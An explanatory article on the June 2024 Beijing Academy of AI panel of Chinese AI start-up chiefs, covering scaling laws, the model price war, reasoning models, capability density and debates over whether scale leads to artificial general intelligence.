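# The June 2024 Beijing panel of Chinese AI chief executives on scaling laws and artificial general intelligence

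## What was the panel, and what was it arguing about?

On 14 June 2024 the chief executives of four Chinese start-ups spoke on a panel at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. They were Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan, Zhang Peng of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Li Dahai of ModelBest. Wang Zhongyuan, the director of BAAI, moderated. All four companies build large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then adapted to answer questions and carry out tasks. The panel discussed whether ever larger models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do.

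They also talked about the price war that had broken out among Chinese model builders a few weeks earlier. The English-language press mostly reported that discussion, and the argument about scale and AGI is much less well documented.

### The host and the occasion

BAAI started work on large models in 2020, well before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. In March 2021 it released Wudao 1.0, which the China Youth Daily report *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话* (贾, 2026) describes as China's first very large model system. The institute has also incubated several AI companies.

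Its sixth conference, held on 14 and 15 June 2024, drew more than 200 researchers and industry figures, according to Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024). It took place at an exhibition centre in Haidian, a district in north-west Beijing, and Global Times' *CEOs of China's AI startups hail rapid development in domestic market* (2024) describes people standing in the aisles on the first morning. According to *AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026), a retrospective in the newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), people in the industry call the event the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television variety show that much of China watches at the lunar new year. The retrospective also traces how the conference's stars have changed. In 2023 they were Sam Altman of OpenAI and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in 2024 the founders and technical heads of China's own model companies,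 and in 2025 the robot makers.

In his progress report at the opening ceremony, as Synced summarised it, the panel's moderator, Wang Zhongyuan, credited language models with the understanding and reasoning that general AI needs. But he did not think that attaching images and other kinds of input to a language model was the final route to AI that understands the physical world. He wanted single models that learn from text, images and video together from the start.

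### The four speakers

Wang Xiaochuan, the founder and chief executive of Baichuan, was the panel's veteran, having run the search engine company Sogou and sold it to Tencent. He built Baichuan around people who knew search. South China Morning Post's *Chinese start-up Baichuan debuts AI assistant powered by upgraded LLM* covers the launch of the company's first assistant, Baixiaoying, which Baichuan promoted for its ability to search. The same article calls Moonshot's rival assistant, Kimi, "popular". Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder and chief executive, was best known for Kimi.

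Zhang Peng was the chief executive of Zhipu, though ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) names Tang Jie as its founder. Zhipu had the longest line of models of the four, developed jointly with Tsinghua University. Slides from Tsinghua University (2024) trace it from GLM-10B in December 2021 through GLM-130B in August 2022 and the chatbot ChatGLM in March 2023 to GLM-4 in January 2024. The numbers in the first two names are billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, so Zhipu had already made one thirteenfold jump in scale.

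Li Dahai, by contrast, was the chief executive of ModelBest, which makes small models. Its MiniCPM models can run on a device instead of in a data centre, and the Chinese news site Huanqiu later reported that they were running in cars.

In July 2024, Fortune (2024) named Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax as the "four tigers" among China's AI start-ups. The business press thus counted three of the panel's companies among the leaders, but not ModelBest. The market was crowded, with over 300 large language models available in China, according to Global Times.

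### The scaling law

A scaling law is an observed pattern in which a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model, its training data and its training compute grow. This error is measured as loss, and compute is the total amount of calculation used in training.

The version of the scaling laws that the industry argues about comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Researchers at Baidu led by Joel Hestness had already reported in 2017 that error falls as a power law with more data, in language models among others, so it is a little generous to treat the 2020 paper as the origin of the idea, as people often do. Kaplan's group measured the effects of model size, data and compute together, which gave companies a curve they could use to plan a training budget.

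For compute, the law has the form

$$L \propto C^{-a}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute and $a$ is a small positive number that researchers estimate from experiments. If a developer multiplies compute by some factor $k$, the new loss is the old loss times $k^{-a}$. The 2020 paper put $a$ at about 0.05, provided that the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more training.

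Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, a fall of about 11%. Another factor of ten removes 11% of what is left, so a hundred times the compute cuts the loss by about 21%. Halving the loss takes $k$ times the compute, where $k^{-0.05} = 1/2$, so $k = 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or about a million.

Optimists and pessimists can both cite that arithmetic. The gains are predictable, which is rare in engineering research and makes a very large investment easier to justify. They are also very expensive, with each step costing ten times as much as the last.

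The formula has two limits that matter for everything the panel discussed. Taken literally, it sends the loss towards zero, but nobody can predict text perfectly, so the curve has to flatten at some point. Loss is also an average over a large amount of text, so a developer who knows that it will fall by 11% still does not know which abilities the model will gain, or whether it will gain any that customers care about.

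Chen overlooks that second limit in *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting*, an article for the Taiwanese technology outlet DIGITIMES. Chen correctly describes the law as a power-law relationship, but then says that parameter count determines a model's capability and concludes that models with a trillion parameters are critical for AGI. Neither claim follows from the law.

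The cost of compute was a particular problem for Chinese companies. Fortune reported that US restrictions on advanced chips were holding them back, and that developers outside China had far more data to train on. BAAI exhibited one response at the conference. It had trained a series of models with China Telecom's research arm, the largest with a trillion parameters, and said this took 9% of the usual computing resources (Synced reported that the training used 112 servers over four months). If that figure is right, developers can get a tenfold gain from efficiency as well as from more chips.

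### Three disputes in one

The debate over whether scaling leads to AGI involves at least three disagreements. The first is whether loss will keep falling along the curve as scale increases by further factors of ten, or whether developers will run out of data, chips or money. The second is whether falling loss is enough, since a model could keep getting better at prediction and still lack something that general intelligence needs. The third is what AGI is and when it will come. The term has no agreed test, so people who give different dates may be predicting different things.

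Taking a side on one of these doesn't commit a person to a side on the others. In the best short record of the dispute, Chen contrasts Yang, who calls the scaling law a fundamental principle for AGI, with Wang Xiaochuan, who holds that scaling alone is insufficient and that AGI requires paradigm shifts in large models. These views are compatible as stated, since scaling can be fundamental to AGI without being enough to achieve it, though Chen presents them as opposed and they probably are in spirit. Whether Yang and Wang disagreed depends on how much Yang thought scaling would leave to be done, and on what each of them would have accepted as AGI.

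### The exchange on prices

The price war is the best documented part of the discussion. In May 2024 ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut their charges for models to "rock-bottom prices", as *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) put it. Alibaba's cloud unit made reductions of up to 97%, according to *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* (Cheng, 2024), a China Daily report on the BAAI conference. At a 97% discount, a customer gets about 33 times as much use for the same money. These large companies had other sources of income. The four speakers ran start-ups whose main business was the models that the large companies were now almost giving away, so one might have expected the speakers to complain.

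Zhipu's Zhang thought that cheap models would become infrastructure, "just like water and electricity", and that model companies would have more room to grow once people could use the product without worrying about the cost. He also defended Zhipu's own price cuts, telling the audience, according to Global Times, that they were "not just a simple price war" because better technology had lowered the cost of running the models.

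Wang Xiaochuan argued that many Chinese companies had trained their own models out of fear of falling behind, without noticing that they were really users. He expected low prices to bring them back to making products with other people's models, which would save money and talent. The waste can be considerable. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, told the 2026 BAAI conference that five months of training with a bad result could cost about as much as blowing up a rocket, as 贾 reports. Three weeks after the panel, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, made a similar complaint about wasted resources at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The argument is a good one, but it suits the people who made it, because a company that gives up training its own model becomes a possible customer for Baichuan or Baidu.

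Li Dahai acknowledged that the price war was partly marketing, but he also saw a lasting trend toward lower prices. He called this the healthy way for model companies to survive and for models to reach thousands of industries.

Yang was the least enthusiastic. He said Moonshot did not "blindly get involved in price wars" and concentrated on improving its model. Cheng gives a longer version of his view, in which AI did perhaps 1% of the work in a typical workflow. Once AI did more of the work than people, he argued, companies selling to businesses could avoid a price war, and competition would return to profitability. The 1% was plainly a guess, and Yang's reported words don't explain why a larger share would have this effect. Presumably he meant that a customer who gets 1% of a job from a model may as well buy the cheapest, while a customer who gets most of the job from it will pay for quality.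 That is plausible for a company whose model is clearly better than the others, but if several models can do most of the job equally well, their makers can go on undercutting each other. The argument also connects Yang's business case to his view of scaling, because avoiding the price war would require a much more capable model.

Li Dahai's forecast is the easiest of these to check, and it has held up. In July 2025 TechNode's *MiniMax CEO predicts another 10x drop in AI inference costs* (2025) described a price war that was still intensifying. Custom projects that had sold for over 10 million yuan in 2023 were being offered for as little as 200,000. Yan Junjie, the head of MiniMax, said that the cost of running leading models had fallen about tenfold in a year and could do so again within one to two years. A prediction Zhang made after the panel has held up less well. At the Shanghai conference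 on 4 July 2024 he said that the commercial logic of the price war was not normal and that it would not last long, according to Wallstreetcn's *Zhang Peng, CEO of Zhipu AI* (2024), but the price war lasted at least another year. His view of models as a utility has held up better, though in June 2026 Wang Jian was still complaining that AI cost too much to use and should be as cheap as paper and pens.

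### What survives of the discussion

The quotations above come from two newspapers. Global Times published its report just after midnight on the night of the panel, quoting Wang Xiaochuan, Yang and Zhang on prices. Cheng's report followed on 20 June and quoted all four men. The two accounts of Wang Xiaochuan's argument agree closely, which gives some reason to trust the rest. Both reports place the remarks at the conference, but neither identifies the session or names Wang Zhongyuan as the moderator. It is fairly safe to infer that the remarks came from the panel because the subject and speakers match.

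The contemporary record is far poorer on scaling and AGI. Chen's article about the July conference in Shanghai gives Yang and Wang Xiaochuan one sentence each on these topics and does not mention Zhang or Li Dahai in connection with them. It does not mention the BAAI panel or say where Yang and Wang spoke. Searches in Chinese found no transcript of the panel and no Chinese news report of it from 2024. The closest account is a recollection in 每日经济新闻 two years later that, after a roundtable at the 2024 conference, very probably this one, audience members surrounded Yang so persistently that he needed the staff's help to leave. The newspaper does not report what he had said.

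## Would larger models keep getting better?

Of the four speakers, Yang Zhilin seems to have had the most faith in scale. In two long interviews a few months before the panel, he had given his reasons for the view that Chen reports. The Chinese outlet Overseas Unicorn interviewed him around the turn of the year, and Tencent News published the other interview on 29 February 2024.

### From prediction to intelligence

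Yang said that in seventy or eighty years of AI research, the only thing that truly worked was scaling. As an intern at Google, he had learned to distrust clever algorithms. He thought researchers should use more scale whenever it would solve a problem, and value a new algorithm mainly for making scaling work better. In his view, a method is worth scaling if it keeps improving as it grows and is general enough to handle any problem. His example of a method that failed this test was BERT, the most popular language model of 2019, which could not write an article at any size.

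Predicting the next word passed both tests, in his view, because prediction is a form of compression. This part of the argument is exact. If a model gives probability $p$ to the word that actually comes next, an ideal code can store that word in

$$-\log_2 p \ \text{ bits.}$$

Yang gave the example of asking for the capital of China. A good model assigns a probability of more than 99% to the first character of "Beijing", so storing that character takes less than 0.015 bits. In a novel, where a thousand words might be about equally likely to come next, the same formula gives about ten bits. Loss is the average number of bits over a large amount of text, apart from a choice of units, so lowering the loss is equivalent to making the compressed file smaller.

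The idea that compression leads to intelligence is a conjecture, which Yang supported with the example of an arithmetic sequence. A model that has learned the rule can restore the whole sequence from its first two numbers, so learning the rule gives the best compression. Real data is noisier. The shape of a water glass is predictable but its colour mostly isn't, so a model should learn the shape and treat the colour as a matter of probability. Yang thought a model that compressed well enough could explain everything in the world that has an explanation.

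That explains why anyone would expect word prediction to produce reasoning. The weak point is that the loss is averaged over all the text. Much of the loss in ordinary text comes from things like names and choice of words, and a model can lower it there without understanding anything better. A wrong step in a proof may add very little to the loss.

Yang also told Overseas Unicorn that AGI would take hundreds of billions of dollars, because scale had to grow by at least another two or three orders of magnitude. If he meant compute, the exponent in the 2020 paper implies that loss would fall by between 21% and 29%. He was betting that a fall of this size would provide most of the improvement needed to get from the chatbots of early 2024 to AGI, provided that researchers also found a way to handle text, images and video in one model and a way for AI to improve without human data.

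### Zhang's narrower claim

Zhang Peng's views on scaling are much less well documented, and those on record are more modest. In November 2024 he thought it was too early to fear a ceiling. Yang's principle would be in doubt if larger models stopped improving well short of AGI, but this would not contradict Zhang, who was only judging the evidence so far.

Zhang went further in a conversation with Fang Sanwen, founder of the Chinese investors' site Xueqiu. Fang asked whether compute, data or algorithms held AI back most, and Zhang said the answer changes over time. According to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, many people at first thought that algorithms were the key and that better ones could lead directly to AGI. Then models grew enormously, and people began to worry about whether the internet held enough usable data.

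Yang could have agreed with most of that, since he also listed architecture and data alongside compute as factors of production. But he treated the other factors as obstacles to clear so that scaling could continue. Zhang gave no factor priority, and on his account a company that kept adding compute while something else was the bottleneck would be wasting money. His view is probably more useful for a company with fewer chips than its American rivals.

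### The objections of 2024

Diminishing returns are built into the scaling law. Critics in 2024 also thought developers had misread the curve as a forecast of abilities, and they pointed out that the industry was under strong pressure to make models smaller.

When the Tencent News interviewer asked whether the technology followed an S-shaped curve, steep at first and then flatter, Yang said yes. This was partly why he thought the gap between Chinese companies and OpenAI might be shrinking. He stayed optimistic because he thought of AI as "a pile of scaling laws" rather than a single law. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each word, can hold more parameters for the same compute. Synthetic data, which is text written by a model, changes how much data a developer has to work with. Yang thought that the later training that shapes a model's behavior also had a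 scaling law, and that it could stop models from making things up if developers found the right data.

He took the shortage of text more seriously. He described AI as a black box with a power cord and a data cord, and thought the next generation would have to run with the data cord unplugged. He expected text to run short during 2024 and thought images and video would postpone the problem by a year or two, after which models would have to produce their own training material. He considered this fairly easy for mathematics and programming, presumably because a computer can check the results, but admitted that nobody had a complete solution for problems in general. He guessed that by 2026 developers might spend ten times as much on generating training material with models as on training with it.

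Yang was too relaxed about chips. He told Tencent News that supply had improved and that chips would not be a major bottleneck for at least one to two years, but Fortune called the effects of the US restrictions already glaring that July. Jiang Daxin, the founder of the Shanghai start-up StepFun, was also optimistic. He considered models with a trillion parameters indispensable for AGI, and Wency Chen's *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says start-up founder* describes him as putting his faith in scaling laws despite China's disadvantages.

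In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a summit in Beijing that the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. According to ChinaTalk's translation, he added that American companies put a huge share of their compute into research on next-generation models, while his side used most of its own just to meet delivery commitments.

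Moonshot's own figures point the same way. Yang had told Overseas Unicorn that he was confident of reaching models trained with $10^{26}$ operations within a year. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, a model it released in July 2025, gives 15.5 trillion tokens of training text (tokens are words or pieces of words) and 32 billion parameters in use for each token. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so

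$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.55 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}.$$

If Yang meant Moonshot's own models, the company was still about thirty times short a year and a half later.

Zhang came closest to answering the chip problem when he credited efficiency for Zhipu's price cuts, and Yang also settled on efficiency.

### A second way to spend compute

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that has learned to work through a problem at length before it answers. Yang discussed it that month with other founders at Apsara, Alibaba's annual cloud conference. (The Zhang Peng who took part is the creator of Founder Park, a start-up community, not Zhipu's chief executive.) According to Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*, the discussion took place amid a heated debate about whether language models had reached a plateau.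 Some people considered o1 the biggest advance since GPT-4 in 2023, while others thought it much less impressive. By November Yang believed that the scaling law still held but that what was being scaled had changed.

The new method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. A developer gives a model that has already learned to predict text a problem with a known answer. The model writes many attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely in future. The developer repeats this with a very large number of problems. No person has to write out the solutions, so the supply of human text no longer limits training.

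*DeepSeek-R1*, a paper that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, gives the clearest early figures. Its researchers applied reinforcement learning to their existing base model without first showing it worked solutions. This additional training compute raised the model's average score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 71.0% without adding parameters. The researchers then used more compute for answering. They had the trained model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 86.7%.

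Size still mattered. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the size, and reached only 47.0%. The two base models came from different companies, so size may not explain all of the difference, but the result fits the view that reinforcement learning adds to the benefits of a large model but doesn't replace them.

Moonshot published its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same month and reported a score of 77.5% on the same competition. In its paper, Moonshot argued, much as Yang had a year earlier, that the amount of available data limits ordinary training and that reinforcement learning offers another way to scale.

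Reinforcement learning also has a data problem, because someone has to supply tasks that a computer can check. Zhipu ran into this problem in 2025. Its founder, Tang Jie, told the Beijing summit that the company's GLM-4.5 model did well at programming when it came out that July, but produced something full of bugs when users asked it to build a playable version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies*. Zhipu responded by collecting many programming environments in which the model could run its code and learn from the results. This works for software, but it is much less obvious how to build an environment that checks a legal strategy or a novel.

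### Getting more from each token

Yang now divides the recent history of training into three stages. 财联社's *月之暗面杨植麟：大模型训练进入第三个阶段* (2026) reports a March 2026 speech in which he said that training used naturally occurring data and human labelling in 2023 and 2024, and checkable tasks that people had selected in 2025. He said that a third stage had begun, and that AI research and development would gradually speed up from 2026.

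At the January summit he had described scaling as a way of turning energy into intelligence. Global Neighbours' *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* reports that he also described it as more than adding compute. The comparison with energy suggests that losses in the conversion matter too. According to Longport's summary of the summit, high-quality data was about to run out and companies were competing on how much a model learns from each token.

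Moonshot had made some progress on this. ChinaTalk's summary of the talk credits Muon, a different method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, with doubling what the model learned per token. When data is the limit, that is as good as having twice as much text. The 2020 paper put the exponent for data at about 0.095, so loss would fall by about 6%. A company can make this kind of improvement without buying more chips, but it can't keep doubling efficiency forever, and its rivals can adopt the same method.

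The other half of the talk was about long tasks. In a standard model, each token attends to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the attention computation. Moonshot's new design, Kimi Linear, avoids this and runs six to ten times faster. Yang said it also outperformed the standard design on long tasks. That matters for agents, models that carry out a job in many steps using tools such as a browser. Kimi K2 could manage two to three hundred steps.

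Tang was gloomier at the same event, saying that the gap with American models might not have narrowed. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* puts the remark in the context of diminishing returns from scaling. Tang still wanted Zhipu to keep scaling what it already understood while it looked for new things to scale.

### Where scaling stood in December 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights, the trained parameters, in November. On 3 December the model ranked first among open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were still some months ahead. Yang had expected closed models to keep their lead, and said in 2024 that the companies that might give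 their models away were the ones lagging behind.

The ranking is good evidence that Moonshot's models kept improving, though Wang Zhongyuan, the panel's moderator, would discount it somewhat. 每日经济新闻's *如何跨越“同质化”与商业深水区？* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he complained that many published rankings were impossible to reproduce, but also said that model performance was nowhere near a bottleneck. The ranking is poor evidence about why the models improved, because since 2024 Moonshot has changed its training method, its tasks and the time its models spend reasoning, as well as their size.

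Scaling did continue, but that is no longer quite the claim people were arguing about in June 2024. They were arguing about whether a larger model trained on more text with more compute would have a lower loss, by an amount developers could calculate in advance. Nobody has shown that this relationship failed, but developers ran short of one of its inputs, text. 凤凰网's *杨红霞：Scaling Law未失效，互联网公开数据已耗尽致讨论减少* (2026) reports that Yang Hongxia, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, said in September 2026 that people had stopped talking about the scaling law because developers had used up the public internet, not because the law had failed. She is correct, but the law is not much help to a company that can't get the ever larger amounts of good data it requires.

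The 2026 claim is that more compute produces better models if developers use it for whatever works best at the time. Tang argues in 钛媒体's *从数参数到算算力* (2026) that parameters only store knowledge and that the amount of computation determines intelligence. This is very different from Jiang's argument about a trillion parameters. It is also much harder to refute, because a developer who stops getting better results from one use of compute can switch to another and still call it scaling.

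Reinforcement learning does not follow the old formula either. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure how results improve with more compute. Their curves were S-shaped, and the level at which they flattened depended on the training method. Scores have to flatten somewhere, since no model can get more than 100% of the answers right, but with a poor method they will flatten at a lower level however much compute a developer buys. DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), an article on a long post by the former OpenAI research executive Lilian Weng, calls scaling laws less reliable than the industry believes.

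Yang held the broader view before the panel met. He had talked about many scaling laws and, a year before DeepSeek's result, had identified mathematics and programming as the fields where models could make their own data. He was wrong about chips, and the broader view gave him no figure comparable to the 11% that the original law predicts for each tenfold increase in compute. Zhang's claim that it was too early to fear a ceiling has held up for two years, but it was much easier to get right than Yang's claims.

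## Is scale enough, or does AGI need something else?

Like Yang, Wang Xiaochuan saw training a language model as a way of compressing text. Yang thought that good enough compression would explain everything that has an explanation, but Wang thought that a compressed copy of human writing could not think beyond what that writing contained.

### What Wang thought was missing

The view that Chen attributes to Wang in July 2024 is compatible with the scaling law. Wang could accept the law's predictions about loss and still deny that a model with a low enough loss, at a price a company can pay, would be generally intelligent. Chen doesn't give Wang's reasons.

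Wang explained his view in a Tencent News interview that September, just after OpenAI released o1. He said that training on text produces intelligence "within the distribution" of the data, so a model's thinking can't go beyond its source material. To him, real intelligence means working out things that nobody has written down. He argued that a model needs an environment that responds to its actions to do this, because the responses contain information that the text lacks. He therefore considered reinforcement learning necessary.

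Wang borrowed a line from Confucius, that learning without thinking leads to confusion and thinking without learning is dangerous. He said a language model had read ten thousand books and was still muddled, while AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, could think but only about Go. He expected the two techniques to merge. He was hopeful because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding the way through a maze is hard, for example, but anyone can see whether a given route hits a wall. Developers can therefore train a model on problems they can't solve themselves.

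The weak point in Wang's argument is the phrase "within the distribution". A model trained on two fields whose experts never read each other's work might combine their results, and it isn't clear whether that would go beyond the data. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes Geoffrey Hinton's opposing view that predicting the next symbol already involves reasoning. If Hinton is right, better prediction should bring better reasoning. Wang's argument is much stronger for questions that only an experiment can settle, because a model can't learn the result of an experiment from text if nobody has run it.

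Wang had talked publicly about reinforcement learning well before o1 appeared, although he made these remarks days after its release and may have adapted his theory to fit it. He said that Baichuan had set up a reinforcement learning team in 2023. The team's first experiment was in classical poetry. Song-dynasty lyrics follow strict patterns, so a program could check a poem's length, tones and rhymes, and Baichuan rewarded the model for getting them right. Wang said that the model then began to write parallel lines without being taught to.

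This supports his argument less than it seems to. Earlier in the same interview, he had listed parallelism among the things the program checked. He also took the result as a sign that reinforcement learning can activate abilities a model already has, which fits badly with the idea that the purpose of reinforcement learning is to get beyond the data.

He was equally sure that images and video did not make a model more intelligent. When OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in early 2024, he stopped his engineers from following OpenAI into video.

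### Li Dahai and capability density

No known report gives Li Dahai's remarks to the panel on scaling, so we can only infer his position from ModelBest's work and his later statements. The company's goal for 2024 was to run a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a personal device. According to slides by Miao of OpenBMB, an open-source community that works with ModelBest, MiniCPM 3.0 did this nearly four months early with only 4 billion parameters.

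ModelBest judges models by capability density, or how much ability a model has for its size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, gave the idea an exact definition. The team came from Tsinghua University and ModelBest. If a model has $N$ parameters, and a reference model would need $\hat{N}$ parameters to score as well, the density is

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{N}.$$

The paper puts the density of the 4-billion-parameter MiniCPM 3.0 at about 3, which means a reference model would need about 12 billion parameters to match its performance.

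Finding $\hat{N}$ is the hard part, because small reference models do no better than guessing on difficult tests. The researchers trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve for how the loss on correct answers falls with size and data. They used stronger models to fit a second curve relating loss to test score. They worked backwards through both curves to convert a score into an equivalent size, assuming that the reference model was trained on a trillion tokens.

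They applied the method to 29 open models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density available doubled about every 95 days. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 51 models and gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University.

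At that rate, density grows in a year by a factor of

$$2^{12/3.5} \approx 11.$$

A developer could match today's 70-billion-parameter model with about 6.5 billion parameters in a year, and with 600 million in two years. The models in the study span only 26 months, so the calculation shouldn't be extended much beyond two years. In a real example from the 2024 paper, covering a shorter period, a MiniCPM model with 2.4 billion parameters matched Mistral-7B, a French model released four months earlier, with about 35% of its parameters. Under the fitted trend, it would have needed about 40%.

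All of this is consistent with the scaling law. The method uses the law to convert scores into sizes, and Xiao and colleagues describe progress in density as a larger exponent, meaning that each increase in size reduces loss by more. They object to building ever larger models. Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, was among the best open models but not among the densest. If a model half the size will be as good in about three months, the owner of the large one has little time to earn back the cost of training it. This is a good commercial argument, but it also serves the interests of a company that sells small models.

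The measure has serious weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models, and that some developers have trained their models on material resembling the tests. They also left out gains from later training or from reasoning at length.

Density is also a limited measure because it counts only parameters. The paper attributes much of the increase to more and better training text, which grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so a model with half the parameters and twice the text needs just as much compute to train. Part of the rise in density is therefore ordinary scaling, with the extra compute going into data instead of size. Users still benefit, since a smaller model is cheaper to run.

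In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested whether the Densing Law holds for facts. A model can't work out a fact such as the year a minor university opened, so it has to store it, and storage takes parameters. Li put 1,400 questions about such facts to models of known size and release date. If the law applied, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

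Two researchers who sign themselves Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis on an earlier version of the data. They flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong and thought the paper's estimates of the size of closed models were badly off, but this result survived every check they tried. They also pointed out that it doesn't refute the Densing Law for reasoning or programming, where small models have improved a great deal. (They called the Densing Law paper itself "very suspect", without giving their reasons.)

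The distinction matters for ModelBest because Li Dahai describes the law in terms of knowledge. At a car show, according to Huanqiu, he told journalists that models' "knowledge density" was rising five times as fast as Moore's law improves chips. But knowledge, meaning stored facts, is the one thing that hasn't become denser. A small model with an internet connection can look facts up, but the assistant ModelBest was showing runs entirely inside the car.

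Even if the Densing Law held exactly, it would not settle whether scale leads to AGI. It describes how quickly small models catch up with the best existing one, and gives no reason to expect an ability that no model has yet had. Li Dahai seems to have wanted both large and small models. At the car show he predicted that large models in data centres would serve the digital world and small ones on devices would serve the physical world.

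### Other Chinese sceptics

Many other Chinese scientists shared Wang's view. Hannas and colleagues reviewed 63 papers and public statements by leading researchers, and found widespread doubt that language models could reach general AI by themselves. They were looking for critics, so their review can't show how common the doubt was.

Many of the people quoted would keep the language model and add something to it. Tang Jie thought the scaling law still had a long way to go but did not guarantee AGI, and argued that models needed to be "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun, the founder and former director of BAAI, also expected the law to keep working, but wanted models to take in input from several senses at once in real time. Their reasoning is similar to Wang's, but they disagree with him about what is missing. Huang, like BAAI's current director, wanted something close to what Wang had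 told his engineers not to bother with.

Zhu Songchun would abandon language models and start again. He runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which he founded on the premise that such models are a dead end, and he compares their achievements to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He listed a lack of mathematical reasoning among their inherent limits, but DeepSeek's competition results, which came out in the same month as the Georgetown report, undercut that claim. However, DeepSeek got those results without adding parameters, so they don't weaken Zhu's main claim that expanding existing models can't produce AGI.

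Zhu heads a rival programme, so his doubts are unsurprising. Tang's carry more weight because he founded a company that makes its money from language models.

### Were reasoning models a new paradigm?

Reasoning models were the largest change in method after the panel, and they lend some support to Wang's claim because he had named their main ingredient. But people who believed in scaling could also cite them as evidence for their own view.

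The change in the source of learning supports Wang's view. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for being right, even when it uses a method nobody has written down. The gains were also far too large to come from slightly more pre-training, and the original scaling law gave no reason to expect DeepSeek's jump on the AIME. Wang thought the language model had become one component of a larger system.

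There is a case for calling o1-style reinforcement learning a form of scaling, because the model is still the same network, producing one token after another. The method needs a strong base model, as DeepSeek's much weaker result with a smaller one suggests, and it improves with more compute. Wang himself guessed that o1 had taken about as much compute and data as GPT-4. Lin Junyang of Alibaba treated reinforcement learning as something to scale, saying in January 2026 that it was still at an early stage and that nobody had fully scaled its compute, according to the transcript published by Geopolitechs.

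Wang's statements support both readings. He called o1 a paradigm upgrade and denied that it was a change of direction. When the interviewer quoted another researcher who had compared pre-training to a gold mine that was running out and reinforcement learning to a second mine, Wang said he saw it exactly the same way, and Yang could have agreed with that comparison too.

One way to tell the readings apart is to give the original base model a very large number of attempts at problems the reasoning model can solve. If it sometimes solves them, reinforcement learning has mostly made the model better at picking out what it could already do, as Wang thought had happened with the poems. If it never solves them, however many attempts it gets, the training has added something that wasn't in the text.

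The problems would have to be proofs or programs. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would get it right at least once in a thousand attempts about 63% of the time.

A second experiment would use the same extra compute to pre-train a larger model. If that model eventually reached the same scores but needed more compute to do so, reinforcement learning would be a more efficient way to achieve the same gains. If its scores levelled off well below those from reinforcement learning, the result would support Wang's argument.

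For a company deciding what to build in 2024, the prediction mattered more than the label. Wang was right that pre-training needed to be combined with reinforcement learning. His description of this as a limit on scaling in general was less convincing, because companies with more compute also get more out of reinforcement learning.

### The search for the next one

Wang didn't think reinforcement learning would be the last step. He predicted that within a few years models would solve problems mainly by writing code, and that they might write programs that generate new neural networks and then merge those networks into themselves. Part of this has come true. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, said at the January 2026 summit that Anthropic's Claude was writing 95% of the code for its own project. Writing software is still a long way from generating a network and merging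 with it, and Yao described the change as gradual.

Tang made the economic case for a new paradigm at the same event. He said a developer can go from 10 terabytes of training data to 30 or 100, but has to ask what another one or two billion dollars will buy. Under the 2020 paper's data exponent of about 0.095, going from 10 to 30 terabytes would cut the loss by about 10%, and going from 10 to 100 would cut it by about 20%, so the last 70 terabytes would reduce the loss about as much as the 20 before them.

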